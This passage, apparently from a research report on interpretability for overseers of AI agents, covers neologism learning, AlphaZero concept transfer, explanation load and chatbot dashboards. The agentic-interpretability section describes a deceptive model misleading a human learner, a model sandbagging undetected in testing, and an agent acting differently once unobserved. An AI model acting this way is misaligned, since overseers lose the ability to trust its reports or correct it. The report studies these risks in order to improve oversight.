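Denamganaï proposes that researchers evaluate NLAs on how well they separate true accounts from equally detailed false ones, and that training reward this directly. The reconstructor's output may already contain the information needed to do this. In preliminary work, a small classifier applied to that output distinguished original explanations from ones with superficial changes 90.3% of the time, compared with 53.3% for the angle. Denamganaï has not yet tested the classifier on accounts that contain false claims.

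Such a test would matter most for claims about beliefs and plans, where researchers don't know which account is true. Researchers could instead cause the internal state themselves, so that they know what it is. They could steer the model's activations in two different directions while it reads the same transcript. A monitor that saw only the transcript could do no better than chance at telling the two cases apart, so a reader that succeeded would have to be using the activations. The researchers would first need to confirm by other means that the steering had produced the intended state, and check that the altered activations still resembled those the reader was trained on. Another option is CHIVE, which tests whether explanations help to predict a model's behaviour better than the text alone does.

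## What can be done when a model's concept has no human word?

Probes, feature labels and natural language autoencoders all describe a model's internal states in words people already use, which works only if the model groups things roughly as people do. Suppose one direction in the activations of Ana's payment agent responds to changed bank details, round sums and emails sent late at night, but not to forged signatures. Clerks have no word for this group, so a labelling tool would probably call it "fraud", the nearest familiar idea. Ana would then suspect honest suppliers who charge round sums, and she might take low activation along this direction as evidence that a signature was genuine.

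*We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) starts from the premise that people and models form different concepts. In one of its examples, OpenAI researchers in 2017 named a unit the "sentiment neuron" because its activation correlated fairly well with whether a text was positive or negative. The name encourages people to assume that the unit tracks what they mean by sentiment. A new label would remind them that they still have to find out where the two concepts differ.

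### Would a longer description do?

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim treat interpretability as a communication problem. People need ways to refer to a model's concepts and to convey their own concepts to the model. Among themselves, people solve this problem by coining words, such as "doomscrolling". The words that survive are neither too narrow nor too broad. A word for the exact position of the chairs around one table would be too narrow to be needed, and "thing" is so broad that it conveys almost nothing.

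Hewitt and colleagues concede that a long enough description in existing words may capture any concept, but they argue that it would be cumbersome and hard to combine with other words. English speakers can turn "house" into "houseboat" and "courthouse", which they couldn't do with a paragraph describing a house.

This concession makes their argument weaker than their title suggests. If a description can capture the concept, people can understand it with their existing vocabulary, only less efficiently. A new word is only a label until someone learns what it refers to. Two accurate sentences would serve Ana better than a new word, since she might meet the concept once a month, but auditors who discuss it every day would gain more from a name.

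New words have a clearer advantage when nobody knows the right description yet. Researchers can attach a word to a set of examples before they know what the examples have in common, and then study how the model uses the word.

### How neologism learning works

A neologism is a newly coined word. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, taught such words to a language model as follows:

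1. Freeze all the model's existing parameters.
2. Add a new token to its vocabulary, and copy the token's embedding from a neutral word.
3. Collect questions, each with one answer that shows the concept and one ordinary answer. After each question, add a request such as "Give me a ~ answer", with the new token in place of the symbol.
4. Adjust only the new embedding, so that the answers showing the concept become more likely.
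5. Ask the model what the new word means.
6. Put the model's description into the request in place of the new word, and check whether it has the same effect.

Training in step 4 uses two quantities. Let *a* be how much the log-probability of the answer showing the concept has changed since training began, and let *r* be the same change for the ordinary answer. Training minimises

loss = −log σ(β(a − r)) − log σ(βa)

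where σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β controls how strongly the loss reacts to a change. With β at 0.2, the loss starts at 1.39, because *a* and *r* are both 0. If *a* rises to 5 and *r* falls to −5, the loss drops to 0.44. If *a* falls to −5 and *r* to −15, the difference between them is the same, but the loss is 1.44. The second term therefore stops training from succeeding by making both answers less likely.

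The new word consists of very few numbers (4,096 in Mistral 7B, a small open model). Nothing else in the model changes, so the model behaves exactly as before on any prompt that doesn't contain the word.

Hewitt and colleagues trained words for seven concepts on Gemma 3 4B, another small open model, and tested each on 100 new questions. They measured how much of the difference between the model's ordinary answers and the training examples each word reproduced:

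gap closed = (score with the word − ordinary score) / (training examples' score − ordinary score)

For example, ordinary answers averaged 42.9 sentences, and the training examples for the "single sentence" word averaged 1.2. With the new word, the model's answers averaged about two sentences, closing 98% of that gap.

The researchers tested two kinds of self-description in the same way. For the short kind, they asked the model for synonyms. For the long kind, they asked it twelve questions about the word, and a stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, condensed the answers into one instruction.

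| Concept | New word | Long description | First synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | 36% | 39% | −1% |
| Short answers | 105% | 110% | 36% |
| Single sentence | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 2% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 17% |
| Refusal | 95% | 76% | 23% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 13% |
| Average | 92% | 83% | 25% |

The model's long descriptions worked strikingly well, given that it had never seen a definition of any of these words. Their success also supports the reply that existing words are enough, since ordinary English did almost as well as the new words on average. Park, Ramamurthi and Terry (2025) found much the same with Mistral 7B in *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering*. A plain instruction to answer briefly closed 94.8% of the gap, compared with 95.5% for a new word. For answers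 suited to children, a plain instruction closed 85.7%, compared with 69.2% for a new word.

But people already had words for all these concepts, so it isn't surprising that existing words could convey them. Hewitt and colleagues came closer to a nameless concept when they trained a new word for answers to which a Gemini model assigns a higher probability than a reference answer. No everyday word describes what such answers have in common. With the new word in the prompt, 67% of answers met the criterion, compared with 28% when the prompt contained five examples instead. This shows that a new word can convey a concept nobody has named, but a written description might have worked too, since the word was compared only with examples. Nobody tested whether people could work out what the word meant.

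The evidence is mixed on whether the words can be combined, which was the main argument for having them. Hewitt and colleagues trained three words together, one each for short, number-filled and more probable answers. When they requested all three properties at once, the combined score was 0.48 out of 1, compared with 0.39 when they used examples in the prompt instead. Park and colleagues trained their two words separately. When they used both in one request, the share of the gap closed for child-friendly answers fell from 69.2% to 23.4%.

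Researchers are still changing the method. Hewitt and colleagues trained only the numbers that represent the new word in the model's input, and did not let the model write the word. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) describes a variant that also trains the numbers used to score the word as a possible output, and uses more varied questions.

### When "lack" means "short"

In an informal early experiment, Hewitt and colleagues asked Gemma for ten synonyms of the word they had trained to produce single-sentence answers. The list included "lack", which seemed to have little to do with brevity. When they added "Give me a lack answer" to ordinary questions, the average length of Gemma's answers fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, about 65% of the way to a single sentence. With the same word, the median answer from Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had not been part of the training, fell from 37 sentences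 to 4.

Hewitt and colleagues call such words *machine-only synonyms*. They look odd or unrelated to people, but reliably produce the same behaviour in a model as the word they stand for. Another example is "unrivaled", which closed 25% of the gap for flattery. Strange requests do not always make a model brief. Gemma also gave "record" as a synonym for the single-sentence word, but asking for "a record answer" did not shorten its answers.

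Familiar words can mislead too. Asking Gemma for a "detailed" answer made its answers slightly shorter, while "precise" closed 48% of the gap for short answers. If Gemma described its own behaviour as "detailed" or "precise", a reader who relied on the usual meanings would misunderstand it. The test in step 6 is useful because it measures a word's effect on the model, regardless of what the word means to people.

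Some synonyms seem to describe the neutral word that training started from. Hewitt and colleagues initialized the "short answers" word with the embedding of "accurate", and Gemma later generated "exact", "precise" and "accurate" as synonyms. The word for frequent use of "like" started from "single", and its synonyms were "solitary", "lone", "isolated" and "single". None of these synonyms closed more than 5% of the gap. Researchers could check whether a self-description reflects what the word has learned by repeating the training from a different starting word.

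Even a description that passes the test can leave out the concept. The long description for "wrong answers" was an instruction to reply with a randomly chosen word or a string of random characters. This closed 127% of the gap, since such replies are certainly wrong. But the description never mentioned incorrect answers, which the training examples had in common. A reader would expect gibberish and might not be prepared for false answers that are fluently written.

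Models sometimes coin words. When Park and colleagues asked Mistral 7B about a new token for child-friendly answers, it produced "Poornessily", which it defined as making things simple and easy to understand. They suspect this was a failed attempt to write the token itself, so it is weak evidence that the model needed a word English lacks.

### Finding chess concepts that people lack

Most neologism experiments begin with a concept people have and teach it to a model. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, began instead with the concepts of AlphaZero, a DeepMind system that reached superhuman strength at chess by playing against itself, without studying human games. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, had found that its network nevertheless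 represented many human chess concepts. Schut and colleagues looked for concepts that human players did not have, and then tried to teach them to grandmasters.

AlphaZero combines a neural network, which suggests moves and estimates who is winning, with a search through possible continuations. The search yields one preferred line of play and many weaker ones. Schut and colleagues assumed that a concept explains the preference and that it corresponds to a direction in the network's activations. For each concept, they looked for a vector *v* that satisfies

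v · (activation in the preferred line) ≥ v · (activation in the weaker line)

at every step of the two lines. If the activations at one step are (3, 1) and (1, 2), the vector (1, 0) gives 3 and 1, so it qualifies. The vector (0, 1) gives 1 and 2, so it does not. Among the vectors that qualify, the method favours those with few non-zero entries, to exclude irrelevant information. For plans that work by avoiding something, such as the loss of a piece, the inequality is reversed.

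The researchers chose where to search, though they did not have to choose any concepts in advance. They used positions in which two versions of AlphaZero, one considerably stronger than the other, disagreed about the best move. They also concentrated on layers where AlphaZero's games produced more varied activations than grandmasters' games. In one of these layers, the activations from AlphaZero's games spanned 8,269 independent directions, compared with 7,857 for the same number of positions from human games.

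This search produced many vectors that were useless or already familiar, so Schut and colleagues applied two filters. The first kept only concepts that another network could learn. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20% of the positions illustrating the concept. They trained it on some of those positions and tested it on others, then compared the results with training the same student on random positions from AlphaZero's games. The student improved much faster with the concept positions. It also improved more with them even when tested on random positions, so part of what it learned was probably chess in general. This filter eliminated 97.6% of the concepts.

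The second filter was novelty. The researchers tried to rebuild each vector by adding up directions taken from human games, and then by adding up the same number of directions from AlphaZero's games:

novelty = error with human directions − error with AlphaZero's directions

They kept a concept only if this was positive for every number of directions they tried, which removed another 27.1%. Fewer than 18 of every 1,000 original candidates survived both filters. "Novel" here means only that the concept fits AlphaZero's games better than grandmasters' games, as AlphaZero's own network represents them. A player may still have had the idea before.

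One surviving concept shows the problem with labels. In one position, AlphaZero moved a bishop to a square from which a pawn could chase it away, then retreated to the square that a grandmaster had chosen immediately. The detour lured the pawn forward and exposed the opponent's king, which could make it worthwhile to sacrifice the queen a few moves later. The obvious label, "provoking a weakness," names an idea every grandmaster already knows and leaves out the new way AlphaZero combined it with other ideas. Schut and colleagues found it difficult to label such concepts without oversimplifying them, so they taught the concepts through examples alone.

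### What did the grandmasters learn?

Four grandmasters took part, all current or former holders of world championship titles. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, an earlier version of the study, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) thanked them by name: Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave.

Each player worked on three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept in each of three phases. They first solved puzzles without help, then studied the same puzzles alongside AlphaZero's preferred continuations, and finally solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody told them which puzzles belonged together or what the concepts were. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

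| Grandmaster | Correct before study | Correct after study |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

All four improved, though the fourth only barely. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12, and call the gain statistically significant. That standard error looks too small. If each concept counts once, eight gains, three zeros and two losses with a net gain of 11 puzzles imply a standard error of at least 0.32. The gain may still be real, but it is much less certain than the published figure suggests.

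The study's lack of a human control group is the larger problem. The grandmasters may have improved because the second set of puzzles happened to be easier, or because the first set had taught them to expect counterintuitive answers. Schut and colleagues acknowledge the second possibility, but argue that players at this level look for unusual moves anyway. They could have tested this explanation by having other grandmasters study AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated positions before taking the same final test. They made this kind of comparison only for the student network.

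The players' comments give some further evidence of learning. One wrote that the bishop's detour was "clever as it provokes h6", the pawn move that exposes the king. That player went from solving none of four puzzles on the concept to solving two of four. Players sometimes mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes on the final test but chose a different one. These answers counted as wrong, so the scores may understate what the players understood.

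The study had only four players, so it can show at most that some of the best players in the world can learn some of AlphaZero's unfamiliar concepts. Schut and colleagues call it a proof of concept. Each player studied different concepts, so when one failed to improve, nobody can tell whether the concept was hard or the player played badly that day. Ordinary club players might learn nothing from the same examples.

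A person can also learn to choose the right move without being able to explain the concept. Even Schut and colleagues found it was not always clear what the puzzles for one concept had in common. An overseer who learned a model's concept this way might predict what the model will do, but struggle to describe the concept in a report or teach it to a colleague.

### Can the model be the teacher?

The grandmasters could study AlphaZero's moves but could not ask it questions. A language model can converse, and Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025) propose in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* that it should use this ability to teach people about itself. They call this agentic interpretability. The model takes the initiative in explaining itself over many turns of conversation and keeps track of what the learner knows and misunderstands, while the learner comes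 to understand the model better. They contrast this with "inspective" methods, which examine the model's internals without its help.

One proposal draws on psychologist Lev Vygotsky's idea that people learn best from tasks that are slightly too hard to do alone but manageable with guidance. A chess tutor based on a language model might detect that a player understands sacrifices but struggles with slower plans, and design puzzles that teach those plans. It could also introduce a new word for the concept that the player could use when asking questions.

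The agent might start Ana's lesson by showing her two invoices and asking which one it would flag. If she picks the one with the forged signature, the agent can infer that she takes its concept to mean fraud. It might then show her an honest invoice for a round sum, which it does flag, and explain the difference. To test whether she has learned the concept, researchers would ask her to predict how the agent would respond to invoices she hasn't seen.

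This is a proposal without an experiment, and Kim and colleagues concede several weaknesses:

- A conversation is an inefficient way to get a complete explanation. It may miss important behaviours, so they consider inspective methods a better fit for high-stakes safety work.
- The method is hard to evaluate because the learner is part of it. Each answer a learner gives changes what the model explains next, so no two people receive the same explanation. This makes results hard to reproduce and methods hard to compare. Kim and colleagues suggest using language models as stand-in learners during development, but the final test still needs people.
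- A conversation leaves no single explanation for others to check. They propose that the model write a summary at the end.
- Models often don't know why they behave as they do. A model may not realise, for example, that it handles long documents badly, so even an honest teacher can give a false lesson.
- The method depends on the model's cooperation. A deceptive model could mislead the learner, and what it has learned about her gaps in knowledge could help it do so.

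In June 2025, Kim and colleagues wrote that most advanced models did not consistently show severe, overt deception, and saw an opportunity to learn from the models while that remained true. By September 2026, OpenAI had found that GPT-6 Astra could underperform undetected when testers told it to. A model's helpful manner is therefore poor evidence that it is cooperating.

For models that may be deceptive, Kim and colleagues suggest questioning the model while changing its internal states. For example, researchers could weaken the direction for mismatched details in Ana's agent and ask the agent why its recommendation had changed. If its answer conflicted with what they had done, it would be either a mistake or a lie, but they couldn't tell which from the answer alone, since an honest model may not know what changed inside it.

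Testing the learner's predictions also offers some protection, because a false lesson should lead to wrong predictions. If Ana's agent kept flagging invoices she expected it to pass, she could discover that it had taught her badly. This would not work if the agent behaved as it had taught her during the test but differently afterwards.

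## How much explanation can a person take in?

Suppose a natural language autoencoder (NLA) wrote 100 words about every token of a 2,000-token transcript. The explanations would total 200,000 words, and an overseer reading 250 words a minute would need more than 13 hours to read them. These figures are assumptions, but they are modest, since the NLA explanations described earlier are about 500 tokens each.

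Ana has far less time. If she has four hours for her 200 approvals, each one gets 72 seconds. At the same reading speed, she could read 300 words, or three explanations, but that would leave no time to look at the invoice.

Some person or program therefore has to choose the three. Suppose that five of the 2,000 explanations reveal the changed account number. A program that picks three at random will include at least one of those five about 0.75% of the time. Suppose a better program includes one 80% of the time, and Ana recognises the problem in 90% of the cases where she sees it. Her chance of catching the fraud is then

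0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72

Even if she never misses anything she reads, she can't do better than 80% unless she finds the evidence somewhere else.

### How many things can a person hold in mind?

An overseer has to combine the information she reads, and she does this in working memory, which keeps a small amount of information available while she reasons with it. In 1956, the psychologist George Miller argued that people can hold about seven items in working memory. An item can be a chunk, a group that someone has learned to treat as one unit. Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) give the example of CIAFBINSA in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*. The nine letters are hard to remember until a reader notices the names of three American agencies, the CIA, the FBI and the NSA.

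More recent estimates are lower. The usability specialist Jakob Nielsen, in *Cognitive Load Is a Budget, Not an Enemy*, puts the limit at four chunks. *A Cognitive Load Theory (CLT) Analysis of Machine Learning Explainability, Transparency, Interpretability* (2024) reports that people may be able to handle only two or three new elements when the elements affect one another. These numbers partly describe different tasks, since repeating a list is easier than working out how its items combine. Designers can't use any of them to determine how many sentences an explanation may contain.

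For example, Ana might read that the account number has changed, that the supplier announced the change by email, that the email came from a new address, and that someone updated the company's records the same day. Each statement is harmless by itself, so she has to consider all four together to see the danger. A fraud specialist would recognise a common scheme, in which a criminal impersonates a supplier, and could treat the four statements as one chunk.

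### Where does the effort go?

Cognitive load theory, which John Sweller developed in the late 1980s to improve teaching, divides mental effort into three kinds. *Intrinsic* load comes from the material, such as the way Ana's four statements depend on one another. *Extraneous* load comes from poor presentation, and the NLA explanation that gave one singer three different real names would impose a lot of it. *Germane* load is the effort of building lasting knowledge, such as learning to recognise the impersonation scheme.

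On this account, designers should remove extraneous load first, because they usually can't reduce intrinsic load without leaving something out. Nielsen similarly argues for allocating mental effort well rather than minimising it. Comparing 12 retirement funds is hard even in a well-designed table. Learning how a product works also takes effort, but it makes every later visit easier.

Later work on the theory has questioned whether the three kinds of load simply add up, which would mean that removing one frees the same amount of capacity for the others. The three seem to influence one another. The load also depends on the reader. Guidance that a beginner needs can get in an expert's way, so one explanation is unlikely to suit both Ana and an auditor.

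According to the 2024 analysis, overloaded readers may give up or attend mainly to information that fits what they already believe. If Ana trusts a long-standing supplier, she might focus on the one reassuring sentence in a long explanation and become more confident. The analysis takes these effects from research in other fields and does not test them on readers of AI explanations.

### What makes an explanation slow to use?

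Two sets of experiments, by largely the same team, measured which kinds of complexity slow people down. *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (Narayanan, Chen and colleagues, 2018) reported the first six experiments, and Lage and colleagues ran six more. The researchers wrote the explanations by hand, as short lists of rules that resembled the output of a machine learning system. The rules described which foods or medicines suited invented aliens, so that participants couldn't rely on what they already knew. For example, one rule was that an alien is sad on a rainy weekend, and another was that a sad alien should get either vegetables and candy or spices.

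In the 2018 experiments, participants saw a situation, the rules and a recommendation, and checked whether the recommendation followed from the rules. The 2019 experiments also asked participants to make a recommendation themselves using the rules, and to say if a change in the situation would affect whether a recommendation was correct.

The researchers recruited 600 crowdworkers for the first set and 900 for the second, but analysed results from only 452 and 367 of them. They excluded almost all the others for failing practice questions, partly to remove people rushing through for the payment. The results therefore describe people who could already follow such rules.

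Each experiment varied one aspect of the explanation. The lists had between two and ten lines, with two or five terms in each conclusion. They introduced between one and five new concepts, or repeated the same conditions up to five times. The table shows how much longer correct answers took with each change. The ranges cover the food and medicine versions.

| Change to the explanation | Extra seconds, 2018 | Extra seconds, 2019 |
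|---|---|---|
| One more line | 3.3–3.8 | 1.0–1.2 |
| One more term in each conclusion | 1.3–1.7 | 1.6–2.4 |
| One more new concept | 4.6–8.4 | 5.9–6.0 |
| Naming the new concepts instead of writing them out | 11.8–15.3 | 7.9–13.0 |
| One more repetition of each condition | 2.1–2.4 | 0.9–1.9 |

Lage and colleagues concluded that new concepts slow readers down more than length does. In their own data, going from one new concept to five added about 24 seconds, while going from two lines to ten added eight or nine. In the 2018 data, the same changes added 18–34 seconds and 26–30 seconds respectively, so length mattered about as much as new concepts. Repetition had little effect in either dataset.

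Complexity had much less effect on accuracy. In one of the 2018 versions, longer lists made people slightly less accurate and additional concepts made them slightly more accurate, perhaps because the harder rules forced them to concentrate. In 2019, none of the changes had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. But the researchers had told participants to put accuracy first and speed second, so people could compensate for a harder explanation by taking longer. In pilot tests with time limits, accuracy was much lower, because participants answered as time ran out rather than risk giving no answer. Ana, who has 72 seconds per invoice, is under similar time pressure.

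Satisfaction generally fell as response times rose. In a 2018 study, each extra line of explanation lowered the average rating by nearly 0.2 points on a ten-point scale. Crowdworkers earn more per hour when they finish quickly, so these ratings may partly reflect their pay.

In the 2019 study, people also took about 9 to 21 seconds longer to answer questions about a changed situation than to make a recommendation, and they got more of them wrong. Overseers often need to ask such questions, such as whether the agent would still have recommended payment if the account number had been the usual one.

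### Why did names slow people down?

Both groups of researchers had expected names to help. In an example from 2018, one rule defined an alien who was coughing or checking the news as "windy", and later rules could use that word. The version without names repeated the full phrase "checking the news or coughing" wherever it was needed. Participants were faster with the longer phrases.

One possible reason is that every name needs a definition, which adds a line. The lists introduced three new concepts on average. In 2018, three extra lines would have added 10 or 11 seconds, which is most of the difference. In 2019, they would have accounted for only about three of the 8 to 13 seconds, so something else must have slowed people down. Lage and colleagues suggest that the definitions may have made the rules harder to scan, and that highlighting the relevant terms might help.

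This result raises doubts about feature labels and newly coined words, which also replace a description with a name. But names had little chance to help in these experiments. Participants couldn't guess from the word "windy" that it referred to coughing. Each question involved a different alien, so learning a name didn't help with later questions. Participants also needed every concept to reach the answer, so a name never let them skip a definition. Lage and colleagues cite a 2016 experiment by Ute Schmid and colleagues in which intermediate concepts sometimes made people faster when they could recognise them.

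Neither set of experiments therefore shows whether names would save time for an auditor who meets the same concepts every day.

### Can designers limit the load in advance?

Abdul, von der Weth and colleagues (2020), in *COGAM*, tried to calculate how demanding an explanation would be before anyone read it. Their charts explained how a model predicted house prices from 12 features, such as the age of the houses in an area. The most detailed version had a curve for each feature, and the simplest gave features a single multiplier each, drawn as a bar. COGAM combines the two by keeping curves for some features and replacing others with bars or dropping them. It estimates the load as

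load = curve sections + 1.83 × straight-line graphs + 0.686 × bars

A new section begins wherever a curve changes direction, so a curve that rises, falls and rises again has three sections. Two such curves and five bars give a load of 6 + 5 × 0.686 = 9.43.

The weights come from the reading times of 305 people, and the statistical model behind them explained only about a third of the variation in those times. In that model, charts with more sections took less time to read when the number of curves was held constant. The formula counts sections as a burden only because charts with more sections usually had more curves. The formula is therefore better evidence that extra curves add reading time than that extra sections do.

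In the main study, 398 people each studied one version of the chart. They tried to redraw parts of it from memory, then answered what-if questions with the chart in front of them. The mixed chart was as quick to read and as easy to remember as the simplest one, while the full set of curves took longer to read and was harder to remember. But people answered the what-if questions most accurately with the full curves and least accurately with the simplest chart. A designer who measured only reading time and memory would not have seen that simplifying the chart made people's answers less accurate.

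Participants rated the mental effort about equally for all three charts, even though their reading times differed. Asking overseers how demanding an explanation is may therefore not reveal which version is harder. Of the 1,858 people who attempted the survey, only those who scored at least 80% on a chart-reading test could continue, so the participants were also unusually skilled. Abdul and colleagues took the low pass rate as a sign that most laypeople couldn't interpret such explanations effectively.

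Simplifying an explanation doesn't always make it much less accurate. In the researchers' simulations on four datasets, some mixed charts were about as accurate as the full curves and had about as low a load as the simplest version. On other data, every reduction in load made the explanation less accurate.

### How many concepts will people accept?

Some explanations list the concepts that count for and against a prediction. *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives an example for an image that a model classified as a bedroom. The explanation contains 37 weighted concepts, including +4.2 for a bed, −1.5 for a coffee table and, strangely, +1.3 for sky. Existing methods used between 112 and 1,197 concepts.

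The researchers divided 125 crowdworkers into four groups. Three groups saw explanations with 8, 16 or 32 concepts and marked which of the concepts were present in each image. From these marks, the researchers calculated which of four scenes the explanation would predict and compared that prediction with the model's actual output. Instead of an explanation, the fourth group saw ten example images for each scene and chose a scene directly.

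| Explanation | Median time per image | Present concepts recognised | Model's output predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 17.4 seconds | 71.7% | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 27.5 seconds | 61.0% | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 46.2 seconds | 56.8% | 63.6% |
| Example images | 11.6 seconds | – | 60.0% |

People spent about 2.2 seconds on each concept when there were 8, and 1.4 seconds when there were 32. They hurried and missed more with 32. The extra concepts did not improve their predictions, which were only slightly better than those of people who had looked at examples for a fraction of the time.

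Participants also chose the length they preferred, after seeing how many of the model's predictions each length explained correctly. Of these participants, 82% chose explanations with 8, 16 or 32 concepts, and only 6% chose 64. Ramaswamy and colleagues therefore recommend a maximum of 32. This limit reflects how much people would tolerate, not how much they could understand. Recognition had already fallen between 8 and 16 concepts, and the researchers did not test it above 32. They also used only images for which the explanation agreed with the model, so the test could not show the benefit of longer explanations being correct more often. They expect that developers looking for faults in a model might accept longer lists than the crowdworkers did.

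### What does a short explanation leave out?

People may need the details that a short explanation leaves out to understand a system. Lage and colleagues cite a 2013 study in which Todd Kulesza and colleagues varied how truthful and how complete a recommendation system's explanations were. They found that completeness was important for forming an accurate picture of how the system worked.

Shortening an explanation can leave out important information. Suppose 40 features are active when Ana's agent reads the suspicious invoice, and a tool shows her the five strongest: "familiar supplier", "matching purchase order", "usual amount", "office equipment" and "payment due". All five are true, but "changed bank details" ranks twelfth because almost everything else about the invoice is ordinary, so she doesn't see it.

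The tool could instead rank features by how much they affect the agent's recommendation. But if the agent represents the changed details and ignores them, their effect is close to zero, and they drop off the list just when Ana most needs to see them. Ranking features by rarity would bring them to the top, along with harmless ones such as an invoice in Portuguese. Each rule relies on a guess about what Ana needs to know, and she can't check that guess from the five features on her screen.

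An auditor with more time could check what the tool discards. Reading 300 discarded explanations of 100 words each would take two hours. If she chose them at random from many transcripts and found none relevant, she could be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of the discarded explanations were relevant. But 1% of a 2,000-token transcript is 20 tokens, so this check would catch a tool that often discards relevant explanations but could easily miss one that rarely does.

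Readers also shorten explanations themselves. *The Role of Individual User Differences in Interpretable and Explainable Machine Learning* (2020) draws on fuzzy-trace theory, the idea that people remember exact information and its gist separately. Someone who reads that a model scored 0.66 may remember both the number and the impression that the model is "predictive". Similarly, Ana might read that the agent *probably* represents the account number as different and remember only that the number is wrong. Among 38 users of automated modelling tools, those who did better on tests of numeracy and reflection reported making more sense of the output. The study was small and relied on self-reports, but it suggests that readers may understand the same explanation differently.

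In *Mediators*, Feldhus, Ravichandran and Möller (2022) propose a conversational agent that would explain a language model's behaviour in short answers, each with only a few cognitive chunks. The reader would ask for more until she was satisfied. In their example, a model classifies a review that calls a film the year's "best and most unpredictable comedy" as positive. The agent first answers that "best" and "unpredictable" mattered most. If the reader asks what would change the prediction, the agent answers that replacing "best" with "finest" makes it negative.

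The second answer reveals a serious fault in the model, which the reader learns about only because she asked. Feldhus and colleagues did not test their proposal on people. The proposal would help a curious auditor more than it would help Ana, who has little reason to ask a follow-up question if the first answer is that the supplier is familiar.

### From ten rules to thousands of features

The alien experiments used at most five new concepts. The sparse autoencoder that Delisle and Tan trained on GPT-2 could use 64 features for a single activation. If each feature took six seconds, as a new concept did in 2019, an overseer would need more than six minutes for one activation and about 213 hours for a 2,000-token transcript. This estimate is too high, because the same features recur and a reader would learn them. Even so, nobody could read such explanations from beginning to end, the way participants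 read the rules.

Writing concepts out in full might lose its advantage when an overseer has to search through thousands of features. Without names, she would have to read a full description of every feature to find the ones she needed. Narayanan and colleagues asked whether the benefits and drawbacks of defining new concepts would change for systems with very large inputs.

The alien rules were also correct and complete by design, so participants never had to wonder whether a line was false or missing. Most claims in the released NLAs' explanations were contradicted or unsupported by the source text. An overseer reading these explanations has to track both what each sentence means and how far to believe it, which leaves her less capacity for deciding what to do.

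## How should internal states be displayed?

An overseer can't read thousands of features or pages of generated explanations in full, so a designer has to choose what appears on her screen. The right choice depends on her task. Ana needs to notice within seconds that something is wrong with an invoice. An auditor may spend a day finding out why the agent recommended payment, and needs to be able to check each step of the answer.

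### An instrument panel for a chatbot

*Dashboards for AI* (Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) argues that chatbots need instruments like a car's fuel gauge or an oven's thermometer. It proposes two displays beside the conversation. One would show the chatbot's model of its user, such as the user's apparent age or gender. The other would show the chatbot's model of itself, such as whether it is treating the conversation as fiction or fact.

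Their example of a user model comes from Portuguese, in which speakers often have to choose a masculine or feminine form of address. In one conversation, ChatGPT used the masculine form until the user mentioned wearing a dress, then switched to the feminine. In English, the same guess about gender could affect the chatbot's advice without showing in the grammar.

For states that matter to safety, Viégas and Wattenberg suggest something like a car's low-fuel light. This would suit Ana, who would only have to notice it, but false alarms could make it useless. Suppose one of her 200 daily invoices has fraudulent bank details, and the light comes on for 95% of such invoices but also for 5% of the others. She would see about ten false alarms a day, and each warning would have only a 9% chance of being real.

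*Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (Chen, Wu, Viégas, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2024) presents TalkTuner, a working system with a panel that displays a chatbot's internal model of its user. It runs on LLaMa2Chat-13B, an open chatbot model. The panel sits beside the conversation and shows the most likely value for the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status, each with a confidence percentage. An attribute reads "unknown" until the conversation contains enough information.

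The percentages come from linear probes. To train them, the researchers had language models write 13,900 conversations with users of a given kind, such as older adults. After the user's last message, they added an unfinished sentence, such as "I think the age of this user is", and trained the probes on the activation at its last token. On conversations held back from training, the best probes were right 94–98% of the time.

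A second set of probes, trained on the last token of the user's own message, was nearly as accurate (91–96%), so the model seems to represent these attributes even without the added sentence prompting it to guess them.

This second set operates the panel's controls. When a user sets the gender to male, the program adds a multiple of the matching probe's direction *v* to the activations in ten layers while the chatbot writes a new answer:

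new activation = activation + 8 × *v*

Chen and colleagues tested the controls with 30 questions per attribute. They generated two answers to each question with opposite settings, then asked GPT-4 to match each answer to its setting. GPT-4 matched them correctly 93–100% of the time, compared with 80–93% when the answers were steered with the first set of probes. The panel therefore uses one set of directions for its readings and a different set for its controls. If a user moves a control and the answer changes, this shows that the attribute can affect the answer, but not that the displayed reading was correct.

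### What did people make of the panel?

Nineteen people, mostly students and researchers with a background in science or technology, tried TalkTuner. Each asked for advice on an outfit, a trip and an exercise plan, using a plain chatbot for one task, TalkTuner's panel without its controls for another, and the full panel for the third. They strongly wanted to see the user model (6.11 out of 7 on average) and to use the controls (6.00). They were also significantly more willing to use the panel than the plain chatbot.

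Nearly half of the users found biased answers by changing the settings. One man asked for a ten-day itinerary for the Maldives, then moved the socioeconomic status setting towards "low", and the chatbot shortened the trip to eight days. Three people got more detailed answers after setting their gender to male. These are individual comparisons, so they suggest biases to test for but don't measure them.

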